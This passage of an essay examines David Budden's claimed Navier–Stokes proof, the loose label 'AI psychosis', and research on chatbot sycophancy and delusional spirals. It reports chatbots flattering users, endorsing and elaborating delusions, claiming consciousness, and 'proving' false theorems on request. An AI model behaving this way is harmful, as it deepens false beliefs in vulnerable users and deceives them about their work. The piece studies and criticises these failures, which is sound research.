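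| Promotion | He wanted attention for his company and may not have believed the claim | Announcements made for an audience, little that anyone can check, and silence once the audience leaves |
| Ordinary crankery | He had a pet solution and no interest in correction | No effort to learn the field's methods, and the same argument again and again |

The bet looks like the most informative fact, but it separates these readings poorly. Suppose each side staked $10,000, and let p be the probability that Budden privately gave to winning. If he cared only about the money, he should have bet only if p was above one half. Now suppose that the publicity was worth V dollars to him whether he won or lost. His expected gain was then

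10,000p − 10,000(1 − p) + V,

which is positive whenever p is greater than ½ − V/20,000. If V was more than $10,000, the bet paid even at p = 0. For a founder with a new company, that isn't an outlandish value for a few weeks of attention. So a man certain of his proof would have taken the bet, and so would a man who knew he had none. The terms fit crankery a little less well. They made the Clay Mathematics Institute the judge, and people with a pet theory tend to distrust official judges.

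The missed deadline is even less useful for choosing between the four readings, because all of them predict it. Overconfident people leave work to the last minute, as Budden apparently did, but a countdown also keeps an audience watching.

Budden's response to coaching is more informative. With Glazer's help he got a file to compile, then presented it as basic results and showed the errors he still had to fix. A typical crank does none of this. He was also listening to a peer, which counts against Jones's last sign. He could still have been deluded in believing that he had a proof or nearly had one, since people with a delusion can reason perfectly well about other things. Promotion seems an unlikely motive, because learning a difficult language over Christmas is a lot of work just to get attention, and showing a screen full of errors is unlikely to impress people.

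Budden's words survive in the thread only in other people's quotations and paraphrases. In his early January complaint about Lean, he blamed Mathlib and not the chatbots. Someone who suspects a delusion could point out that he still trusted the chatbots and had shifted the blame elsewhere. But he also admitted in the post that the work was unfinished, and people often blame their tools when a software project runs late. Budden is not known to have replied to Jones or responded to the label.

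Sincere overconfidence fits these facts with the fewest extra assumptions. It explains the stakes, the willingness to learn and the shrinking claims. Promotion is also possible, and both explanations may be true, since founders often believe what they advertise. But Olšák's "common belief" is a guess about motive, based on little more than the existence of the start-up. Budden's known posts can be explained without a delusion, though they don't rule one out, and it is hard to see how a post on X could.

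### What clinicians saw in two published cases

Two psychiatric case reports from the same months give an idea of the evidence that would be needed.

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describe a 26-year-old woman they call Ms. A. She worked in medicine, had used language models before and understood how they work. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a prescribed stimulant, but had never been psychotic or manic. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. She wanted to know, among other things, whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find.

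She stayed up another night pressing the chatbot. It warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, speaking rapidly and jumping from idea to idea. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

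Three months later the delusions came back. By then she was off the antipsychotic and back on the stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling. She was also using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time the delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Pierre and colleagues think the relapse supports the possibility that a chatbot's role is "more coincidental than causal". They are firmer about the first episode because they had the chat logs, and they conclude that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming those delusions. The hospital's discharge diagnosis was "unspecified psychosis", with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

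The other patient resembles Budden more closely, at least superficially. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025), published on 30 December, describes a 41-year-old man who did freelance work with AI and wrote about what he called AI "quantum research". He worked longer and longer hours with AI and hardly slept. After a disagreement with his parents, he went to a hotel, where he came to feel that "unseen forces were at play" and were targeting him because of this work. He called the police, who took him to an emergency department.

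The doctors there found him disorganised, and he wandered off the point when they asked what had happened. His father said he had been yelling about AI and used cannabis, testosterone and growth hormone. Laboratory tests supported the report of drug use, and the man had previously had psychosis caused by steroids and cannabis. Caldwell and Ho identified delusions of persecution, of reference (he connected a symbol he had generated with AI to one from his childhood) and of grandeur (he thought he was a pioneer of quantum research). He declined admission and left the next day.

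A reader of the man's writings would have seen only his grandiosity. The doctors learned of his fear, lost sleep, drug use, earlier psychosis and disordered speech from an examination, laboratory tests and a parent. Even with this information, they could not establish whether he had had auditory hallucinations. They thought drugs had contributed significantly, and they noted that no standard exists for diagnosing "AI psychosis".

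Posts on X supply almost none of this information about Budden. They don't show how he slept, what he was like in conversation, whether anyone close to him noticed a change, or what he said about the proof in private. They are also a skewed sample of what a person thinks, because people write them for an audience that rewards boldness. His technical background doesn't settle the question either way, as Ms. A's case shows.

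Pierre and colleagues are similarly cautious about press reports of people who became delusional with no psychiatric history. They argue that without a careful clinical interview, a reporter may miss an undiagnosed mood disorder, stimulant use, a bereavement or a lack of sleep. Fortune (2025) reported that Allan Brooks had "no previous history of mental illness", which a newspaper can hardly verify. But the evidence about Brooks is far richer than the evidence about Budden. Adler read Brooks's whole transcript, and Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, reports Brooks's own claim that ChatGPT made him "spiral into delusion" and destroyed his reputation. Budden has published neither a full transcript nor any such description of himself.

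### The rule against diagnosis from a distance

The American Psychiatric Association's code of ethics has had a rule about cases like this, now called the Goldwater rule, since 1973. It grew out of the 1964 presidential election, when the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was psychologically fit to be president. About 2,400 answered, and almost half of them said he was unfit. The magazine printed their comments, some of which included diagnoses such as paranoia. Goldwater sued for libel and won.

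The rule covers anyone in the public eye, including people who have disclosed information about themselves through public media. A psychiatrist may talk to the press about psychiatric matters in general, but it is "unethical for a psychiatrist to offer a professional opinion" about such a person without having examined them and obtained proper authorisation to speak. A psychiatrist who had read all of Budden's posts would still need both to examine him and to get his permission. In 2017 the association's ethics committee clarified that the rule also covers professional opinions about a public figure's behaviour or speech, even if the psychiatrist does not name a disorder.

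One reason is accuracy, since a diagnosis depends on history, observation and ruling out other causes, as the two case reports illustrate. Another is that a wrong guess can harm a person who never agreed to an assessment. People who see psychiatrists diagnosing strangers on television may also be slower to consult one.

The rule has serious critics. Some psychiatrists argue they have a duty to warn the public about a dangerous leader. Others point out that their colleagues give opinions in court from records alone, and that years of public footage can reveal more than an hour's interview with someone who has reason to lie. Neither objection is strong here, because Budden held no public power and the record consists of a few weeks of posts about mathematics.

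The rule binds only the association's members, so Jones did not break it. It is still a useful standard for him, because everyone faces the same limits on what they can learn from a distance, and a commentator has less training to overcome them. The rule also permits general questions about the subject. In *Reports of ‘AI psychosis’ in patients are emerging*, for example, the psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon (2026) asks whether conversational AI might worsen or trigger psychosis in vulnerable people.

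### Prothean Systems' proof of both answers

A company called Prothean Systems also announced a Navier–Stokes proof that winter. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer with a background in physics who blogs as aphyr, criticized its paper in detail in *Trudging Through Nonsense* in early 2026. In October 2025, Prothean had claimed to have passed all 400 tests of ARC-AGI-2, an AI benchmark that had only 120.

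The new paper described the prize as a choice between proving that solutions always stay smooth and demonstrating a blow-up for specific starting conditions, then said, "This system achieves both." Kingsbury compared this to being asked whether all apples are green or at least one is red, and answering yes to both. He is right for flows with no external force. Someone could still claim both of Clay's statements A and C without contradiction, because A assumes no external force and C allows one, but the passage Kingsbury quotes doesn't mention forcing.

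Its evidence was a demonstration on a website, which fails for simpler reasons. An incompressible fluid cannot pile up anywhere, yet one of the demonstration's "solutions" squeezes everything into a single point and another pushes it all away from the centre. Kingsbury read the code and said, "It's not even a fluid". He found that the particles move under four kinds of imposed acceleration and a drag term but do not affect one another, so there is no pressure or viscosity.

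He found the same pattern in the company's other products. The paper advertised a new compression method with ratios above 800 to 1, but the demonstration used DEFLATE, the usual method for zip files, and displayed fake log messages about "Knowledge Graph Patterns" while it ran. A tool marketed as able to predict improvements to a car's performance calculated its figures from the characters in the vehicle's identification number. Prothean was offering licences to organisations.

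The commercial evidence is much stronger for Prothean than for Budden. Prothean had products on sale, and their code fabricated impressive results, whereas Budden's known files visibly failed when anyone ran them. Fake log messages do not prove intent to deceive, because if a chatbot wrote the code, its owner may have believed the messages as readily as any customer.

Kingsbury seems to have had this in mind. He wrote that intentional false claims about a product are fraud, but asked, "What is it when one overlooks LLM mistakes?" He also asked what to call it when a person sincerely believes what a chatbot has made up, repeats it to others and spends months on it. He did not answer these questions or use the word "psychosis".

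### Whether the loose usage is worth keeping

Kingsbury's unanswered question is also the best argument for "AI psychosis" in its loose sense, because the pattern he describes is real and English has no settled word for it. "Fraud" implies intent, "crank" suggests a lifelong temperament, and "mistake" is too mild for something that can take up months. In *AI Psychosis*, daveshap calls the term a colloquialism that spreads easily on social media, and distinguishes an emotional kind, such as falling in love with a chatbot, from a less discussed "intellectual/cognitive" kind. Budden's supporters and critics could presumably agree that if any such label applied to him, it would be the second kind.

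The term also has some value as a warning. Jones wanted to reach executives who assume that only fragile or isolated people lose their bearings with a chatbot, and "confirmation bias" would not have alarmed them. "AI psychosis" can also be kinder than "crank" or "self-promoter", because it puts part of the blame on the product instead of all of it on the person.

Even when people intend "AI psychosis" as slang, however, viewers have every reason to take it as a medical claim. Jones speaks of "symptoms", his podcast description refers to "a psychiatric risk", and he expects the condition to enter the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. Clinicians who use the phrase mean something narrower. Hudon uses it as shorthand for psychotic symptoms, and nobody has reported any in Budden. If the term covers both a woman in hospital who believes that her dead brother is speaking to her and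 an engineer who overrates his proof, counts of "AI psychosis" will mean very little, and people with the serious condition will be easier to dismiss.

The phrase also implies that AI causes the psychosis. The University of Kentucky's *The True Edge of AI Psychosis* objects to how headlines frame the subject and describes the clinical cases as the result of someone who is already struggling using a technology that feels warm and always available. The causal claim is even weaker for Budden, because people announced false proofs of famous theorems long before chatbots existed, and nobody knows what he would have claimed without one. Belshaw, in *On 'AI psychosis'*, considers the term pejorative and doubts that it helps. He prefers to compare heavy reliance on AI to an addiction to betting or social media feeds, which varies from person to person. That comparison avoids the stigma of psychosis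 but fits Budden no better, because little is known about how much he used chatbots.

The most serious objection to applying the label to a named person is that he cannot dispute it without seeming to confirm it. Jones counts insisting that one is right and one's peers are wrong as a symptom, so if Budden had replied that he was well and his proof was nearly finished, the reply would have counted as further evidence. By contrast, he could have refuted the mathematical criticism at once with a complete file that compiled and stated the right theorem.

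The claim could be rejected without the label, as Buzzard's first-day verdict on the code shows. The label might prompt somebody to help, but a friend is better placed to do that than a stranger with an audience. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* opens with a man, given the name David, whose friend had posted a request for a second opinion on a programming project. David looked at the code, which made no sense and mostly did not run. He asked his friend what it was and whether he could explain more about it.

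## How a chatbot's agreement can strengthen a false belief

Many people now ask a chatbot for a second opinion on their work. The chatbot's approval is evidence that the work is sound only if it is more likely to approve sound work than unsound work. A user who overestimates that difference can become nearly certain of something false, even if they do everything else right.

### What three approvals are worth

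All the numbers in this example are invented. A user thinks their proof of a famous problem has a 1% chance of being right. The chatbot approves 90% of correct proofs and 60% of wrong ones, but the user thinks it approves only 10% of wrong ones. The user asks three times, and the chatbot approves the proof each time.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is simplest with odds. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Each approval multiplies the odds by the chatbot's approval rate for correct proofs divided by its approval rate for wrong ones. The user takes this factor to be 0.9/0.1 = 9, but it is really 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the three approvals are independent, the two calculations are:

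User's odds: 1/99 × 9³ ≈ 7.4, a probability of 88%

Justified odds: 1/99 × 1.5³ ≈ 0.034, a probability of 3.3%

Even 3.3% is probably too high, because the answers are unlikely to be independent. Whatever made the model miss an error in the proof once will probably make it miss the error again. If the later answers merely repeat the first, they add no evidence.

| | Three independent approvals | One approval, repeated twice |
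|---|---|---|
| User's assumed rate (10% of wrong proofs approved) | 88% | 8.3% |
| True rate (60% of wrong proofs approved) | 3.3% | 1.5% |

Correcting either mistake alone would bring the user below 10%. The user needs both to reach 88%.

A rejection from this chatbot would be more informative than an approval. It rejects 10% of correct proofs and 40% of wrong ones, so a rejection divides the odds that the proof is correct by 4. Someone who rewords the question until the chatbot approves, and forgets the earlier rejections, ignores the stronger evidence.

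### When the answer depends on the user's opinion

The chatbot in the example gives the same answer whatever the user believes. A sycophantic chatbot adjusts its answer to the user's opinion. That answer changes the user's opinion, which then affects the next answer. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026).

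A simulated user starts out 50% sure of each of two answers to a question, one true and one false. In each round, she states an opinion at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 70% sure of an answer, she has a 70% chance of stating it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer. In an impartial reply, it reports one of them at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make it up. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule before the next round.

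Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted the conversations in which the user became 99% sure of the false answer at any point, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

Chandra and colleagues' "naïve" user assumes that every reply is impartial. Each reply therefore multiplies or divides her odds on the false answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and she becomes 99% confident in it once misleading replies outnumber truthful ones by 12. The chance of this is less than 0.8% with an impartial chatbot, because its replies favour the truth on average, but it happens half the time with a fully sycophantic one. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, such spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. They cite an estimated sycophancy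 rate of 50% to 70% for leading models.

They also simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled naïve users less often than the sycophantic one at every setting above zero, so in the model, flattery adds to the harm of false information.

Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. One was to stop the chatbot from lying. A truthful chatbot can still choose which fact to mention, and with two facts to choose from, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one that supports the false belief, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. The other remedy was to warn the user. An "informed" user knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and estimates how much from its replies. She spiralled far less often, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery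 became easy to spot. When the researchers combined the remedies, the truthful sycophantic chatbot misled informed users more often than the lying one did, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The dramatic figures are for the naïve user, who does perfect arithmetic but is wrong about her source, as in the proof example. An informed user cannot be fooled often, because a person whose 99% confidence is well calibrated is rarely 99% sure of a falsehood. If she starts at 50%, her chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". They answer that small risks therefore matter at scale.

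The user's initial confidence also matters. Someone who honestly gave her proof a 1% chance would usually tell the chatbot that it was probably wrong, and a sycophantic chatbot would agree with that too. The model explains how a belief someone already half holds can grow stronger, but it explains little about how an improbable belief starts. It also assumes that what users say reflects how much they doubt, which may not be true of people who hope for good news.

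### The amplification spiral

The chatbot in that model can only report evidence, whereas a real one writes paragraphs in the user's own style and adds ideas of its own. In June 2026 Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, a review in the Nature journal *Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience*, proposed that three features of chatbots combine into what they call an "amplification spiral":

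- Linguistic alignment: the chatbot copies the user's wording and sentence structure.
- Hyperpersonalized generation: it produces new material out of the user's own ideas and history.
- Sycophancy: it validates what the user says and does not challenge it.

A single turn of the spiral might go like this:

1. The user describes an unusual idea in their own terms.
2. The reply uses the same terms, so it seems to come from someone who understands.
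3. It adds something the user had not thought of, such as a name for the idea or a link to an event in the user's life.
4. It endorses the enlarged idea.
5. The user adopts the addition and writes back with more confidence, and the next reply builds on that.

Augustin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that models agree more readily with beliefs that users state confidently and in the first person. If so, users get more agreement as they grow more confident. A chatbot can also continue the conversation indefinitely, whereas a friend would eventually get tired or annoyed.

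*Researchers Identify 3 Key Drivers Behind ‘AI Psychosis’* (Yildirim, 2026), a news report on the paper, presents the three features as successive steps. The paper proposes that the features work together but gives no fixed order.

The paper separates hyperpersonalized generation from sycophancy, and one of its press cases shows why. A Connecticut man, whose story ended in a murder-suicide, asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. It agreed that the receipt needed "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis" and claimed to have found references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. The reply confirmed his suspicion, as agreement alone would have, and also gave him new things to be suspicious of. The paper also cites press coverage of Allan Brooks and the published case of Ms. A.

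Each feature has some independent support. One cited study found that 16 language models adjusted the length and style of their replies to match the other speaker. Another, of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, found that the model adapted to the user almost immediately, while users adapted to the model more slowly. Preliminary experiments suggest that sycophantic replies make people more certain of what they believe.

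The evidence that the features combine into a spiral is much weaker. Augustin and colleagues chose their sources by judgement instead of searching systematically, and they call the spiral a way to generate hypotheses. Most of the press cases include no psychiatric assessment. The spiral also doesn't explain why so few people are affected, because alignment and personalization are present in almost any useful conversation with a chatbot. A good test would vary one feature at a time, and nobody has yet done this in people with delusions.

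An earlier paper, *Technological folie à deux*, simulated a similar loop. Each conversation began with a user who suspected that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. A separate model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10, and the ratings rose as the conversations went on. But the user was also simulated and showed confirmation bias from the start, so the result mainly shows that two programs can make each other's messages more paranoid.

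### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, so most tests use an invented user and score only the chatbot's replies. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted scenarios of 12 turns each and found that every model tended to perpetuate the invented user's delusions.

Twelve turns is short compared with the weeks that real cases take, so Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) used a much longer conversation in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*. In September 2025, a researcher talked to GPT-5 for 116 turns while posing as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself "Anima" and claiming to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality. The team then gave this transcript to five other models as if it were their own conversation,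 and had each respond to a set of worrying new messages. They repeated the test with only the first 50 turns and with no history. Human raters scored the replies.

GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro produced high-risk replies, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant produced mostly safe ones. A longer conversation history tended to make the risky models worse and the safe ones better. The safe models often took responsibility for "their" earlier messages and used Lee's trust to steer him towards help.

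This comparison is careful, but it is based on only one fictional man. *SimAI* (2026) used the same scoring method with 42 simulated users. Claude Opus 4.5 again had the lowest risk and GPT-4o the highest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between.

Most such tests don't include a comparison user who is upset but not deluded, so it can be unclear whether a model responds badly to the delusion or to the distress. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) addresses this by running each simulated person through matched conversations, with and without a delusion. Tests of this kind still cannot show whether a chatbot's agreement strengthens a real user's belief, because the simulated users are scripted.

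### What real chat logs show

To study the user's side, researchers need transcripts from people who went through such an episode. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom belonged to a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time on a test sample.

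More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, as when it called one suggestion "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, so false discoveries were a common theme and not peculiar to Brooks.

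These percentages come from spirals that went badly enough for someone to report them. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group, and GPT-4o may have flattered contented users just as much. They also found that conversations ran longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or expressed romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to elicit these messages.

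Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same logs to study who influences whom. Their statistical model uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether each new message will endorse a delusion, and allows the influence of each message to fade. A version in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fitted the logs far better than one in which the chatbot merely echoes the user.

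The user's immediate effect on the chatbot was about four and a half times as strong as the chatbot's on the user, but it faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbot's effect was larger. The strongest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, and on average it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion. Once a chatbot has called an idea brilliant, that praise becomes part of the text it continues from. This would help explain why Gemini, with none of that history, gave Brooks such a different answer.

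Mehta and colleagues caution that this does not prove causation. Their method shows that a chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's later ones, but something outside the log, such as several nights without sleep, could be causing both. The labels may also exaggerate the link. The labelling model received the three preceding messages along with each target message, so it may have labelled a bare "yes, exactly" as delusional because of what the chatbot had just said.

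### Anthropic's count of ordinary conversations

Logs from a support group cannot show how common this is. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, the week before Budden's announcement. Their study, *Who's in Charge?*, came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a user coming to hold false beliefs, or making judgements or taking actions that do not reflect their own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from none to severe.

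Some users relied almost completely on Claude's judgement. They asked it whether a partner was manipulative and accepted its answer, or sent its draft messages unchanged and later regretted it.

Conversations with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality made up 0.076% of the total, about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, about one in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In these conversations, Claude most often validated what the user already thought and rarely made up false information. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which is worrying because companies use this kind of feedback to train their models.

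The first of these rates is close to OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for psychosis or mania, but it is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's is a share of people. The ratings are also approximate. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and confusing "moderate" with "severe" could easily change a figure as small as one in 1,300.

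Fewer than 1% of software conversations showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. This is only weak reassurance about technical users, because the filter removed purely technical exchanges and a rater can identify a false belief about a proof only if it can detect the proof's errors. A model that approves bad proofs would tend to rate the resulting conversations as harmless.

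### Reinforcing a belief and causing psychosis

These studies give good evidence that chatbots endorse and elaborate on false beliefs, and fair evidence that doing so strengthens those beliefs. Whether chatbots make healthy people psychotic is a separate question. Augustin and colleagues use an existing distinction between an "amplifier", which worsens symptoms a person already has, and a "catalyst", which brings on new symptoms in someone who was well. They conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which asks whether the condition deserves its own diagnosis, uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because causation has not been established.

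Causation is hard to establish partly because delusions have long incorporated current technology. Patients once believed that radios or televisions were controlling them, and few psychiatrists would say that these devices made them ill. Heavy chatbot use may also be an early symptom that looks like a cause, since a person entering a manic episode sleeps little, has grand ideas and wants to talk, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would have had a first episode in any given year even without a chatbot.

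Nobody knows how many people use chatbots heavily and stay well, so the published cases cannot show how often heavy users become ill. Better evidence would come from following heavy users and similar light users over time and comparing how many became ill. Ms. A relapsed largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which shows that the same patient can become deluded with or without it.

The word "psychosis" may also be too broad for many of the cases. Nicholls and colleagues note that the cases typically involve delusions without hallucinations or disordered thought. Augustin and colleagues think that belief in conspiracy theories and life in a cult are better comparisons than schizophrenia for people who were previously healthy. Conspiracy believers and cult members reinforce one another's false beliefs without being ill. The user in the proof example is not ill either, and reaches 88%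 by misjudging the chatbot.

### How newer models differ

The chat logs and many of the press stories mostly involve GPT-4o, and newer models often do better. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in November and December 2025. The messages came from an invented user whose odd experiences develop into psychosis. Four trained raters recorded when each model began to treat the user's experiences as a possible mental health problem.

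| Model | First day it raised a mental health problem | Days on which it advised stepping away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the problem on day 6, and the gap between it and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, shows how much can change from one version to the next. A model can also react too early. Sterna and colleagues count Haiku 4.5's reaction on day 3 as a different kind of failure, because the user had so far described only mild oddities. Each model was tested in only one conversation, and the script continued regardless of the replies.

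*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including some from 2026, by having each write the next reply at every point in 589 excerpts from the real chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. The share of replies containing delusional content rose from 32.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% for the newer GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Not every company has made the same progress, as a version of Grok 4.20 still produced such content about 70% of the time.

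In real conversations, each additional 100 messages of history still raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional content by about four percentage points, whereas in the test with Lee more history made the safer models more careful. Lee's transcript is a blatant case, in which a chatbot claims to be conscious and a man thinks he can edit reality. Real conversations are usually less obvious, which may be why the extra history did not help there.

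Jones says Budden was using ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, so the evidence about GPT-4o may not apply to him. GPT-5.2 Instant, from the same generation, was one of the two safer models in the test with Lee. But developers can train a model to recognise the signs of illness in Lee's messages, and a wrong estimate in a proof about fluids contains no such signs. *DelusionEval* scored sycophancy separately from delusional content, and GPT-5.4 was no less sycophantic than GPT-4 Turbo. Both were sycophantic in about 21% of their replies.

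## Whether expertise protects a user, and which checks work

David Budden had been a director of engineering at DeepMind, so he presumably knew far more about how chatbots work than most users. But he was not known for work on partial differential equations, the branch of mathematics that includes the Navier–Stokes problem. Jones thinks knowledge of the subject is what counts. "You plus AI is just you with a tool", he says in Learning Library's transcript. No known experiment has tested experts using a chatbot on the hardest problems in a field other than their own, but several have tested parts of the question.

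### Do people who know AI judge themselves better?

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. Participants worked with ChatGPT open beside the questions and had to send it at least one message about each. Afterwards they estimated how many they had answered correctly. A second study of 452 people added a group without ChatGPT and promised everyone a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

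| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without ChatGPT | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Aalto University titled its press release for this research *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, but the second study does not support that title, because people without ChatGPT overestimated themselves just as much. The title fits Study 1 better, although that study had no control group of its own and compared its participants with an earlier sample of people who had worked without AI.

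Some of the error was in overestimating ChatGPT. Participants in Study 1 thought it would have solved nearly 18 of the questions alone, but it averaged under 14. More than half described trusting it heavily, and many simply pasted in the question and accepted the answer.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked the ChatGPT users to rate their own understanding of AI. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2 in both studies. In Study 1, someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would have overestimated their score by less than one question more than the average user did. The correlation may exist only because people who overrate their test scores also overrate their knowledge of AI. The studies therefore don't show that knowing about AI makes people overconfident, but they give no sign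 that it makes them better judges of their own work.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests why skill in one field might not help in another. A novice's unaided essay usually reads like a novice's work, which gives the writer some warning, but with AI a novice can produce text that looks like an expert's. An engineer who reads mathematical notation fluently might be especially exposed, because a bad proof about fluids could look right as far as the engineer can judge.

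Trusting oneself too much, however, is a different mistake from trusting a chatbot too much. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants who overrated their own performance relied significantly less on an AI system than the others did, and they did worse. People also underestimate how much they will use AI. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) said they would use it for 33% of a set of tasks but used it for 47%.

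### What agreement does to certainty

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on the effect of an agreeable chatbot. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, another with one that questioned their views, and a third with the unmodified model. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and other political topics. The third used three companies' models and separated the effect of facts from that of validation.

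Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants more certain and more extreme in their views, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence relative to the average. Chatbots that challenged them lowered their certainty, but participants thought these chatbots were highly biased and the agreeable ones unbiased.

One-sided facts accounted for most of the rise in certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Technical users who think compliments don't work on them therefore still have reason to worry about one-sided facts.

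Similarly, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they had been right. Telling participants that a response came from an AI made no difference, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. This is only indirect evidence about experts, because a professional knows much more about why models flatter than the label "AI" conveys.

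### Asking models to prove false theorems

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because researchers can ask for a proof they know is impossible. To build the *BrokenMath* benchmark, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected more than 600 problems from that year's mathematics competitions and had a model turn them into plausible falsehoods. One Olympiad problem asked for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asked for a proof that it has none. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed the altered problems, which left 501.

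GPT-5 had the best result among 11 models, but it still missed the flaw and "proved" the false theorem 28.5% of the time. The rate was 33.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

A model that does this might just be mistaken. To test this, Petrov and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement. It had "proved" 55.5% of the same statements in the main test, but it tried to prove the opposite in 97.7% of cases, so the request largely determined which side it argued.

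On the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false theorems when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it could not. If this pattern extends from competitions to research, a request for a Navier–Stokes proof in December 2025 was the kind most likely to produce a bad proof, because nobody had solved the problem.

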